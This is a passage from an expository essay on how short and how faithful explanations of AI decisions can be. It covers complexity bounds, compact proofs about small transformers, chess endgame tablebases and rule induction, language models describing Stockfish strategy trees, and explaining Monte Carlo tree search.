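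This advice goes further than the inequality justifies. Suppose the correct output is the record of 1,000 coin tosses. Its complexity is about 1,000 bits, and no system can predict it with an average loss below 1,000 bits. The loss alone therefore satisfies the inequality, and "the coin is fair" is a short and completely faithful explanation of the best possible predictor. So the inequality requires a long explanation only when the correct outputs are complex and the system can still predict them. Suzuki and Wang prove that such cases exist, using a fixed string without any pattern as an example. They hypothesize that human language is another case, since programs wrote poor text until very large models arrived, but they can't calculate whether it is.

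A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of the answer. For a single input, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation longer than the answer, give or take the small terms. The required explanation can still be long if the answer is a picture with millions of pixels, but if the answer is a paragraph that a person can read, the inequality allows an explanation of about the same length.

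### Why search escapes both theorems

Chess shows that these limits may mean little in practice. The rules of chess and the minimax procedure fit on about a page of code, or some 20,000 bits. If the program searches every line to the end of the game, it plays perfectly from every position. By Rao's theorem, the shortest perfect explanation is then no longer than a page, and this code is such an explanation. But no existing computer could finish running it from the opening position.

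For a single move, Suzuki and Wang's inequality requires even less. Picking one of about 35 legal moves takes log₂ 35, or roughly 5 bits, so the complexity of the best move, given the position, is at most about 5 bits plus a constant. If an engine always plays the same move in a given position, the name of that move is enough to compute the probability of every move, which is 1 for the named move and 0 for the rest. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "queen takes d5" is then a completely faithful local explanation of why the engine chose that move, even though it only restates the choice.

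Suzuki and Wang let the output include the system's internal states, so an explanation can be required to cover the engine's calculations as well as its move. For a six-ply search, the output would then contain the values of about 1.9 billion positions. It would be enormous but not complex, because the one-page program can regenerate all of it from the starting position. The shortest completely faithful explanation of this output is therefore still roughly the program plus the position.

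None of this contradicts the theorems, which give minimum lengths and don't guarantee that a short explanation will be useful. But in the theorems, the difficulty comes from the amount of information a system contains, whereas a chess program contains little information and does a lot of computation with it. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they left out running time. They note that modern neural networks also reuse the same weights many times, so their computations are even larger than their lists of weights, and they suggest that future work look for limits that depend on time.

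### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988) describes a measure that does count time. The logical depth of an object is the time that a program of nearly the shortest possible length needs to produce it. More precisely, one chooses an allowance of s bits and takes the running time of the fastest program that produces the object and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program (Wikipedia, *Logical depth*). Without a limit on length, the fastest program would usually just print the object, and the logical depth would be only the time that printing takes.

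The coin-toss table and the table for the odd-number rule are both shallow. The shortest program for the first contains more or less the whole table and only has to print it, and a one-line program fills in the second almost at once. Complexity Explorer, which offers courses on complex systems, describes deep objects as "containing internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history", which both random and trivial objects lack. A list of the best move in every chess position would probably be very deep, because a page of code can produce it but, as far as anyone knows, only after an immense computation.

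Logical depth describes search much better than program length does, but only when applied to many positions together. A single move is shallow, because a program that prints "queen takes d5" is about as short as any other program that produces it. A long list of moves is deep, because a program that prints the list would need far more bits than the page of code that computes it.

Logical depth also measures how long a machine takes to find something, which may differ greatly from how long a person takes to check it. A short program could find the factors of RSA-2048 by trial and error only after an astronomical amount of time, but a single multiplication would confirm them. Conversely, a neural network can produce an answer in a fraction of a second through billions of multiplications that nobody can follow. Because logical depth depends on the shortest program, no general method can compute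 it either.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose measuring how well someone understands a neural network by the length of a proof they can write about its accuracy and the accuracy that proof guarantees. Suppose someone wants to prove that a network answers correctly at least 95% of the time. The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to write a shorter proof, because they can cover many inputs with one argument.

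They tested this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had a single layer and had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the team could also check every one.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights and worked out how the networks do it. A transformer component called attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these networks, increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so if the input contains 50 and 53, the 53 gets about 40 times as much attention as the 50. The network then copies the number that received the most attention. A number's position in the list makes almost no difference.

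The team turned this explanation into 102 different proof strategies. Some used only a small part of it. For example, they proved that if a network is right on certain simplified inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full input from which they came. Other strategies used the whole explanation and replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations. Wherever a proof lacked exact information, it had to assume the worst possible values. The results for some of the strategies, averaged over the 151 networks, were as follows:

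| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate the attention and the minor parts more cheaply | 2 million | 28.3% |

Using a little understanding of the network thus made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowered the guarantee much more steeply. A proof that relied on all of the one-sentence explanation, that the network attends to the largest number and copies it, could guarantee only 70%. Some of the other 30 points were lost because the explanation omits small features of the network, and some because the proof had to assume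 the worst about those features.

The two strategies that guarantee 70.2% and 34.9% accuracy differ in how they handle quantities that depend on each other. Suppose two parts of the network both respond to the largest number in the input. The cruder proof finds the worst case for each part separately, even if one occurs when the largest number is 10 and the other when it is 60, which cannot both be true of the same input. The better proof uses the same largest number for both parts, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy for roughly the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, those that approximated the network's weights more closely tended to guarantee higher accuracy.

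The main obstacle is that small errors can add up. The attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of numbers. A simple approximation of their product is very accurate. A proof can save work by approximating each matrix separately, but it then has to assume that the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof no longer guarantees anything useful. In reality the errors mostly don't build up, but the team had no short argument for why and could show it only by carrying out the multiplication. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of this that a person could understand. As one remedy, they suggest estimating the typical case instead of proving a limit for the worst case, though this would give up certainty.

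Even the shortest of these proofs takes about two million steps, so nobody would read it. Its length shows how much computation a person's short explanation saves when a computer checks the network's performance on all inputs. It doesn't measure anything about a single answer, because running the network once proves what it outputs for a given input without giving a reason.

Researchers can, however, use proof length to choose between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to take two reorderings of five objects and output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had reached different conclusions about how such networks work. Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that both teams had missed, and turned their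 own explanation into a proof. The proof ran three times faster than testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't derive any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations.

Wu and colleagues require the program that checks these proofs to return a valid lower limit on accuracy even if the explanation is false. A wrong explanation can therefore only produce a weak guarantee, and a plausible style has no effect on the score. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends using compact proofs to test causal explanations that researchers have obtained by any other method.

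So far, people have had to write such proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for automating this work by turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder rewrites the activations in many layers of a network as combinations of a limited set of features, which researchers hope will correspond to recognizable concepts. The proof is simplest if one feature dominates at each artificial neuron, because it can then leave out how features interact. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average. When the team trained the crosscoder to avoid interactions, the share rose to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% more error in reproducing the activations.

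The recipe yields meaningful limits for some individual layers of that model, but the errors add up across layers, so the proof guarantees nothing about the whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gets firm guarantees for narrower claims. Its algorithms look for a small part of an image-recognition network that provably agrees with the full network on every input within a limited region, such as all slight variations of one picture. Nobody has yet produced a short proof of how well a network the size of current language models performs overall.

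## Perfect endgame play and the attempts to reduce it to rules

Programmers have worked out the best move for every chess position with only a few pieces left, though nobody can do this for the whole game. Players look these moves up in endgame tables, also called tablebases. The tables show for certain whether a move is good, because they are based on every line of play to the end of the game rather than on an estimated score. They contain no reasons, though, and since the 1970s researchers have tried to extract rules from them that a person could learn.

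### Working backward from checkmate

A table-building program starts by listing every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. For king and queen against king, there are about 40,000 arrangements, not counting mirror images. The program marks the positions in which Black is checkmated, then those from which White can move into a marked position. Next it marks the positions in which every legal move by Black leads to a marked one. It repeats the last two steps, each going one ply further from checkmate, until it finds no new positions to mark. Once it has done the same for Black's wins, every position still unmarked is a draw.

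Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and White moves the king to c6. Black's king can now go only to b8 or d8, and the queen then mates on b7 or d7. The program works backward from the two checkmates to the first position, which it records as a mate in two. A second program can check any entry by comparing it with the entries one move later. A person can do the same quickly if they trust those later entries, but otherwise has to follow the moves all the way to mate.

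Most tables also store a distance, which may be the number of moves to checkmate, to the next "conversion" (a capture or promotion that leaves a simpler win), or to the next capture or pawn move. Which move counts as best can depend on the distance used. In one position with queen against rook, the best move by distance to conversion takes the rook and leads to mate on move three, while the best move by distance to mate leaves the rook and leads to mate on move two.

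Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, kings included. There are about 424 trillion such positions, and the most compact set of tables takes up 18.4 terabytes. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, generating that set took five months. For eight pieces, Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set by the physicist Marc Bourzutschky. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote until something is captured. These 500 trillion positions are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but they include about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. The files take up about 69 terabytes. Lichess doesn't expect complete eight-piece tables soon.

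The seven-piece files use only about a third of a bit per position, which is possible because similar positions often have the same result. This compression helps computers but not players, who still get one result at a time when they consult the table.

In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black could draw on move 66 only by moving the bishop to the corner square h1. According to Lichess, analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the eight-piece table now confirms it instantly. If a player asks why another bishop move wouldn't work, the table's answer is that it loses, along with a number of moves. This contrastive answer is correct but doesn't help in a position where the bishop stands elsewhere.

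### Strong players and very long wins

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who built some of the first tables, used one to defend with a rook against Walter Browne, then US champion, who had a queen. Except in a few positions, the side with the queen can win the rook or give mate within 31 moves. Browne failed to do so in fifty, after which a player can claim a draw if there has been no capture or pawn move. He studied the ending, tried again, and won the rook on the fiftieth move.

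Experts were wrong about the result of two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz described a defensive setup that they thought would hold the draw, but the tables showed that the bishops generally win. It can take 66 moves to win the knight and 78 to give mate. In 1988 the international chess federation, FIDE, raised the fifty-move limit to 75 for this and a few other endings, then withdrew the exceptions in 1992. The tables didn't supply a method, and Edinburgh researchers who built a strategy program for this ending in the 1980s relied on the expertise of the endgame scholar John Roycroft.

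Other endings are far longer. The table below counts moves to conversion, with perfect play by both sides and no fifty-move rule:

| Pieces on the board | Ending | Longest known win |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Two knights against a pawn | 115 |
| 6 | Rook and knight against two knights | 243 |
| 7 | Queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight | 517 |
| 8 | Rook, two bishops and a pawn against queen and pawn | 584 |

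The better-known record is a seven-piece mate in 549 moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) explains that White starts with a queen and a pawn and promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves. The rest is the queen-and-knight ending in the table, so the number is higher because it also includes the moves up to the promotion and those needed to finish the game.

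The record for the longest win roughly doubled with each added piece up to seven, a pattern known as Haworth's Law, so people expected about a thousand moves for eight. *Eight-piece tablebases* reports that Bourzutschky's results suggest the law may fail with eight pieces. The 584-move win is only 13% longer than the seven-piece record, and it needs an unusual position in which both bishops stand on squares of the same color and the two pawns block each other. A longer win may still be found, since nobody has computed all the eight-piece endings.

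The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the six-piece wins, in which every move is perfect, and found that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned the game the day before.

### The human window

Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, argued that people can use a program's knowledge only if it is small enough to remember and needs little enough calculation to work out in the head. He called this range the human window. An endgame table needs hardly any calculation but far too much memory, while a one-page minimax program is easy to store but needs far too much calculation. Usable rules would have to lie between the two.

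Michie cared about this because he wanted computers to advise professionals. His *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* defined an expert system as a source of both advice and explanation. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983), a thesis from Michie's group, gives an example of what can happen without explanation. In 1975 output at a Hoogovens steel mill fell sharply after the company installed an automated control system. The operators didn't fully understand its decisions, so they stood back until things were clearly going wrong and then intervened too late.

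A program can find rules in a table. Ross Quinlan's ID3 program, from 1979, builds decision trees, in which the answer to each question leads to another question or to a verdict. It starts with a small sample of positions and finds a tree that classifies them correctly. Then it tests the tree on all the other positions, adds some of the misclassified ones to the sample and builds a new tree. It repeats this until no errors are left.

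Quinlan applied ID3 to king and rook against king and knight. Its trees correctly identified the positions that the knight's side loses within two plies and those it loses within three. According to Shapiro, Quinlan's rules were five times as efficient as the best ones written by people. But they covered only the last few plies of an ending in which a win can take 40 moves, and they were hard to read. Cendrowska (1987) called ID3's trees one of its major weaknesses, because they can be incomprehensible and often require the user to supply irrelevant information. Rules written by hand could be just as hard to read. Shapiro mentions an earlier table of 48 rules for king and pawn against king that was correct but "completely opaque to human inspection".

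### Shapiro's structured induction

Shapiro's solution was to have chess experts divide an ending into smaller problems that they could name. ID3 then found a small tree for each problem, and a top-level tree combined the results. Shapiro wanted "brain-compatible" rules, meaning rules that a person could understand and apply mentally to any position.

The first test was king and pawn against king, with Black to move, which has 83,622 positions. Players learn this ending through a few ideas, such as the square of the pawn. If Black's king can't step into a square whose side runs from the pawn to the far edge of the board, the pawn usually promotes without help. Shapiro's tree for this idea had 17 nodes, counting questions and verdicts. Removing two questions about rare special cases cut it to 13 nodes, and it was still right 99.998% of the time. Shapiro classified every position correctly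 with five such trees and a top-level tree.

The harder test was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn on a7, one step from promotion. None of the chess books that Shapiro consulted covered this ending. White wins 129,825 of its 209,718 positions. The top-level tree asks five questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

| Question | Verdict if yes | Positions settled |
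|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Can Black exploit a simple delay to the promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does Black control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White stalemated? | Not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

A skewer is an attack along a line on two pieces, here White's king and the new queen behind it. When the king steps aside, the rook takes the queen. If the skewer is delayed, the rook first has to drive the king into line with a check. The question about simple delays has its own tree of further questions, such as whether White's king is in check or on the promotion square.

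The complete solution has nine trees with 108 nodes in total, no tree uses more than seven questions, and all 209,718 verdicts are correct. For comparison, Shapiro gave ID3 all the basic questions at once, without the experts' division into problems. The resulting 50 trees were also correct and took about 15% less computation. They were slightly smaller, averaging 96 nodes, but Shapiro judged them much harder to understand.

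The experts' division also gave ID3 information that the examples did not. With the division, ID3 needed only 61 example positions to build the nine trees. When Shapiro gave it the same 61 examples without the division, its trees were right in 72% of positions on average, compared with 62% for answering "won" every time.

The figure of 108 nodes doesn't include the code behind the 36 basic questions, which averages about fifteen statements per question. Someone who can spot a skewer at a glance doesn't need that code, but a beginner would have to learn each pattern first. A later experiment by Michie and Bain shows how much learning can depend on such ready-made concepts. They had a program learn which placements of king and rook against king are illegal. It did very poorly when it had only primitive descriptions of the board, but produced highly accurate trees after another program had built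 more useful concepts from those descriptions.

The evidence that people could follow Shapiro's rules comes mainly from those who built them. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, could inspect the trees and supply positions that they got wrong. Shapiro knew nothing about the ending at first but could later discuss it with Kopec as an equal. This is encouraging, though testing new players who had been given the rules would have provided stronger evidence. Gaines (1995) later rebuilt the solution as general conclusions with exceptions, a form that can be much more compact. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines considers the older forms, trees and rules, generally hard to understand on substantial problems.

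Even a correct and readable rule can give the wrong reason. The experts had suggested asking whether White is already checkmated, but ID3 dropped the question because others happened to produce the right verdict. In one position, White's king is checkmated on a8, the promotion square. The program correctly classified the position as not won, but on the grounds that the king was delaying the pawn. Shapiro thought it vital to classify positions for the correct reasons and proposed letting experts require certain questions in a tree.

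The trees also show only whether White can win, not which moves to play. This matters little when the winning plan is usually to promote the pawn, but for a 517-move win, such a tree would leave out nearly everything a player needs to know.

### Rules for whole games

Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, looked for rules that choose moves in ordinary games rather than endings. They turned seven patterns, including the fork, the pin and the skewer, into rules. A 1992 program had learned these patterns from examples. Each rule suggests the move that produces its pattern, if the pattern is available.

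Krishnan and Martens tested the rules on 325,830 positions from games played on Lichess. For each move a rule suggested, they measured how much worse an engine rated it than the engine's own best move. They used two engines, Stockfish and Maia. Maia imitates human play, and they set it to roughly a beginner's level. By Maia's ratings, five of the seven rules did better than random moves, and Krishnan and Martens concluded that the rules resemble a beginner's play. By Stockfish's ratings, all seven did worse than random moves, with average losses between 339 and 748, compared with 328 for random moves.

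The comparison with random moves isn't quite fair, since each rule was scored only on the positions it applied to, and mistakes may be more serious in positions with a possible fork or check. Still, a plausible reason for the poor results is that the rules, as the paper words them, cover whether a move creates a fork or a check but not whether the opponent can take the piece that gives it. They also extend only one ply ahead, so they would miss the queen capture from the children's puzzle book, where the fork on c7 becomes strong only after Black has recaptured. The rules are short, but they leave out the calculation that makes a tactic work. Krishnan and Martens didn't test whether people can learn the rules, and assumed that they are easy to interpret because rules generally are.

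### What it means to have no rule

When people say that an ending has no rule, they may mean that no short rule exists, that nobody has found one, or that one exists but people can't apply it. The third is true of every ending, because the program that builds the table is itself a short rule, but nobody can run it in their head. Because the program is short, the table has low Kolmogorov complexity, even if its files take up terabytes.

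Anyone who claims that no short rule exists therefore has to limit the amount of calculation as well, as Michie's window does. Even that limited claim is very hard to prove, because the results in an endgame table, unlike those in the coin-toss table, aren't random. It is much easier to show that a particular list of questions is inadequate. If two positions get the same answers to every question on the list, but one is won and the other drawn, no rule based on those questions can be correct, however long it is. Shapiro calls this a clash. A clash rules out only that list, because adding another question may resolve it. For pawns on the edge of the board, it took eight rounds of revision to find a list without a clash.

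Perhaps nobody has found a rule only because nobody has looked in the right way. The masters Shapiro consulted believed that no one could write out complete rules for the ending with the pawn on a7. The first version of the rules took four weeks and was right in 99.1% of positions. Six more weeks reduced the errors to 15, which Shapiro fixed in under two hours once a table was available for checking. Nobody has a comparable method for queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight. Krabbé's bafflement at long wins suggests that players are far from finding one, but it doesn't show that none exists.

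Players can also be good at an ending without being able to state its rules. Masters find king and pawn against king almost trivial, yet Shapiro found only vague and incomplete rules for it in chess manuals. Rook and pawn against rook is harder. Roycroft told Shapiro that even the greatest experts could neither state correct rules for it nor reliably judge its positions and choose the right moves.

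## Programs that put a search tree into words

A program may be able to describe in a few sentences what to do in one position, even where nobody can state a rule for the whole class of positions. Chess programmers long neglected such explanations. Björnsson (2024), in a survey of explainable AI in chess programs, says that explaining decisions was sacrificed in the pursuit of playing strength. Language models have made it much easier to turn an engine's output into readable text, but judging the quality of that text is harder.

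### From Stockfish to a paragraph

Cui and colleagues call their task strategy verbalization. A description should be short but still prepare the player for replies that depart from the main line.

The puzzles have a fixed length. At each of the solver's turns, the program uses Stockfish to find the best move and keeps only that one. At each of the opponent's turns, it keeps Stockfish's three top-ranked replies. For a puzzle in which the solver makes three moves, this gives a strategy tree of 25 moves, compared with about 2,500 if the tree included all 35 or so replies at each of the opponent's turns. A language model receives the tree as a data file, with the instruction to "keep it short and sweet", and writes a description that another player could follow.

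This tree contains only the results of Stockfish's search, which may examine millions of positions to find each of the solver's moves. It leaves out every alternative the solver had. From a description of the tree, a player can therefore learn what to do after each reply, but not why a different first move would have failed.

Cui and colleagues score a description by how well a player does with it, because a description can read well and still omit the line of play that matters. The player reads the description and makes the first move. The program tries Stockfish's top three replies, records the player's answer to each, and continues from the answer that Stockfish rates worst for the player. This repeats until the puzzle ends. The score is Stockfish's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the player's chance of winning from the final position.

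In their tic-tac-toe example of why side lines matter, the second player follows a fixed list: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise take the center, then a corner, then a side. This gets a draw against an opponent who starts in the center but can lose to one who starts in a corner, so someone who tested only the usual center opening would miss the flaw.

The test is still fairly lenient. It includes only three replies, and the engine that built the tree picks them using the same ranking. A player who follows the description correctly will therefore face only replies that the tree covers.

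### What players did with the descriptions

On 100 puzzles from Lichess, o3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, achieved these average scores:

| What o3 had besides the position | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 |
| The names of relevant concepts, such as "fork" | 0.611 |
| The strategy tree itself | 0.851 |
| A description of the tree, also written by o3 | 0.813 |
| The same description after revision | 0.851 |
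| Stockfish's moves (perfect play) | 0.877 |

The first description closed about three quarters of the gap between o3's own play and perfect play, and the revised one closed 90%. The concept names didn't help at all, presumably because a player who knows there is a fork somewhere still has to find it. When the language model had to write a description from the concept names alone, it sometimes invented moves. In one puzzle, both models that Cui and colleagues tried recommended capturing with the queen, although the only legal capture was with the king.

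The model revised its description by criticizing and rewriting it up to three times. In that same puzzle, o3's first description said that Black's king captured a knight on d6, and the revision corrected the knight to a rook. But revision helps only if the model can recognize its mistakes. The weaker model gpt-oss-120b turned a short description of the same puzzle into several paragraphs that said Black's position was lost, although Black was winning a rook. Over all 100 puzzles, its revisions lowered o3's score from 0.795 to 0.678.

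Cui and colleagues then tested 30 university students on 30 puzzles from the 2003 children's book. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3. Perfect play would have scored 0.722.

| What the students had | Three replies tested | Main line only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| The book's solution | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| o3's description | 0.513 | 0.604 |

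Both o3's descriptions and the book's solutions helped. Students scored higher on the main line with o3's descriptions, but slightly higher with the book's solutions once side lines counted. That second difference, 0.018, is too small to support much of a conclusion by itself, since individual students' scores typically differed from the average by about 0.12. A clearer sign is that including side lines in the test lowered scores by 0.091 with o3's descriptions and by 0.042 with the book's solutions.

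This is surprising, because o3's descriptions cover more side lines. For the queen capture on d5, the book gives only its one sentence about the knight fork, while o3 lists an answer to each of three replies. Possibly a reader who understands the fork can work out what to do when Black declines the queen, whereas a reader given a list has to read it closely and match it to the board. The study doesn't test this, but it does show that someone who checked only the main line would have misjudged which text was better for these students.

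A language model would also have been a poor substitute for the students. When o3 solved the same puzzles, it did better on both tests with the machine-written descriptions, and with them it played perfectly on the main line.

### How length and reader affect the score

A description grows much more slowly than the tree it describes. In one puzzle where the solver makes two moves, increasing the number of replies from one to five expanded the tree from 3 moves to 11 but only about doubled the length of the description. With six replies at each turn, some of the data files were too long for o3 to read. Cui and colleagues found that players did about equally well with the text and with the tree, so they didn't need most of what the text leaves out.

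Some of the saving in length is real compression, as when o3 covers several lines with one statement that Black comes out a rook ahead in all of them. But Cui and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes dropped whole branches in longer puzzles. A reader can't tell from the text whether a missing reply was left out because it is harmless or by mistake.

The score also depends on which player reads the description. The o3 descriptions that raised o3's own score by 0.191 raised gpt-oss-120b's by 0.385, from 0.195 to 0.580, because the weaker player had more room to improve. In Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, o3 played imperfectly even with the full tree, which gives the moves to make. It scored 0.083 unaided and 0.453 with the tree, well short of the 0.651 for perfect play. Cui and colleagues suspect that o3 treated the tree as a hint and relied on its own weak play for the rest. They acknowledge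 that their method measures how well a description works for a certain class of players, not its general quality.

The method also does not measure whether a description gives the engine's reasons. A different engine that preferred the same moves would produce the same tree, and so the same text. A description that conveyed every move correctly but made up all the reasons could get a perfect score. Cui and colleagues test whether a description conveys a strategy, which is useful to know for teaching, but finding out what caused a program's choice requires a record of how the program made it.

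### Monte Carlo tree search

Most attempts to explain search trees concern Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps statistics on every option it tries. It became popular through Go, where a position has about 200 possible moves and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function. The program judges a position by playing the game to the end from there many times, originally with random moves, and counting how often each side wins.

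According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a typical search consists of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree it has built so far, choosing a move at each turn.
2. When it leaves the tree, it adds one new position.
3. It plays the game to the end from there. (Many newer programs use an evaluation function or a neural network instead.)
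4. For every position along the way, it adds one to the number of visits and, if the game was a win, one to the number of wins.

The best-known rule for the first step, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + C √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the move, w is the number of those that ended in a win, N is the number of visits to the position in which the program is choosing, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few visits, which shrinks as the visits accumulate.

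Suppose C is 1 and the program has won 60 of 100 games with move A and 5 of 10 with move B. A's value is 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82, and B's is 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next despite its lower win rate. If the program keeps winning half its games with B, it tries B about 38 more times before returning to A.

When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. Win rate alone is less reliable, because a move that has won three games out of three could easily have been lucky. The selection rule keeps returning to moves that do well, so a high visit count implies both a good win rate and plenty of evidence for it. *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* (2026) notes that programs can also make the final choice in other ways.

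The evidence for the chosen move is therefore statistical, and the evidence against the others may be very thin. In Monte Carlo tree search, a move may have few visits simply because its first few games went badly, whereas the moves that alpha-beta pruning skips cannot change the result. Someone who inspects the stored tree can at least see where the evidence stops. *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (2026) points out, as an advantage of the tree, that it makes the boundary between explored and unexplored regions explicit.

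Chess shows how this can go wrong. A move may do well in most continuations and still lose to one precise reply. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, examined 50 complete grandmaster games for positions where a search eight plies deep strongly disagreed with a search of two plies about the value of the best move. Such traps occurred in 52% of the games. Their own Monte Carlo program, with 50,000 rounds per search and a standard evaluation function, played only about as well as a two-ply minimax search. (AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength in chess by combining this kind of search with a neural network.)

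The averages are also slow to correct. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and a position has an average of 0 after 1,000 visits when the program finds a forced win there. According to a formula derived by Ramanujan and colleagues, raising the average to 0.7 takes about 2,333 more visits, all of them wins. The stored average therefore includes many games the program would no longer play, and an explanation that quotes it as the program's current estimate may be far off.

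### Naming the statistic that decided

The move chosen from such a tree may not have the best win rate, so the obvious explanation, that it did, may be false. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that fills in sentence templates with statistics from the search. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the program's chosen move had an estimated win probability of 54.04%, and another move's was 0.02 percentage points higher. The program's explanation correctly gives the visit counts, not the win probability, as the reason for the choice.

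In one position from Gomoku, or five in a row, 95 moves had a higher estimated win probability than the chosen move, and the best of them had an estimate of 100%. The explanation attributes the choice to another statistic, which measures how well a move does when a player makes it at any later point in the game. This explanation is causal because it identifies the quantity that decided the choice.

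The explanation would puzzle most players, though, because it says both that 89 of the 221 available moves are a "highly likely win" and that the position is balanced. This probably happened because the program spent 1,111 of its 4,671 rounds on the chosen move, which left an average of about 16 for each of the others. With so few rounds, a few lucky games can give a move a win rate near 100%, which the template words as a "highly likely win". Each number in the explanation is correct, but a reader who doesn't know how many games it is based on will misunderstand it.

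### Answering questions about a recorded search

Users may want an answer to a specific question rather than a summary of the whole search. Qian, Miller and Zhao (2025), in *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining*, cite three such questions from earlier work by Baier and Kaisers: why the program recommends this action, what it recommends in certain possible futures, and why it doesn't recommend some alternative. The first two mostly concern the well-explored part of the tree. The third is the contrastive question that Miller's review recommends, and it often concerns an option that the search explored little.

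Lu and colleagues designed a system that stores the search tree at each decision and answers questions in four stages. First, a language model, Llama 3.3, identifies the type of question and the position, action or sequence of actions it is about. Next, hand-written rules check whether the tree contains enough evidence for an answer. If it doesn't, the program runs more simulations, starting from the position the question is about instead of from the beginning. Finally, the language model writes an answer from the visit counts, average values and risks in that part of the tree.

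They tested it on FrozenLake, a simple game in which a character crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so the character often slides in an unintended direction, and even a sensible move can end badly. The test had 21 questions, each with a recorded tree. The language model identified the type of question correctly in 18 cases, the position in 20 and the sequence of actions in 19, but the action in only 15. The rules correctly determined whether the tree held enough evidence in all 21 cases.

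Lu and colleagues checked whether each answer included the essential facts, which were the program's decision, the action the user had asked about and the risks. Of the 21 answers, 15 included all the facts that applied. An answer could pass this check even if what it said about the decision, the action or the risks was false. The researchers didn't test the extra simulations separately, and no users took part.

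In their example, a user asks why the program chose to go left. The answer is that Left had the best average value, −0.733, compared with −0.761 for Right and −0.789 for Down. It gives 363 visits for Left but no visit counts for the others, so the user can't judge whether such small differences mean anything. According to the answer, the program rejected Down because of its high risk of 34.1%, but a few lines later the same risk is 78.4%. Left's risk was 58.4%, so if the first figure were right, Down would have been the safer choice. The answer omits the fourth direction, Up.

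An earlier system by some of the same researchers leaves less of this to the language model. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which explains the decisions of a program that assigns vehicles to trip requests in a paratransit service. The team defined 26 types of question about these decisions. A language model translates the user's question into a logical formula, ordinary code evaluates the formula on the search tree, and a language model puts the result into words. The team tested 620 questions, some about the service in general. An automatic checker rated 68% of the full system's answers as factually consistent when it used Llama 3.1, compared with 26% of the answers from Llama 3.1 alone.

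The drawback is that experts have to write the question types and formulas for each new problem, which Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid. But if code looks up each number once and passes it on, the answer is less likely to contain two different risks for the same action. No one has compared the two systems on the same questions, so it isn't clear how much accuracy the more flexible one loses.

### Evidence gathered after the decision

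The extra simulations raise a problem that better wording can't solve. Suppose a program runs 1,000 rounds, tries move C in four of them and loses all four. It plays A, and a user asks why it didn't play C. The system treats four visits as too few, so it plays 500 more games from C and finds that C wins 30% of them, against 60% for A.

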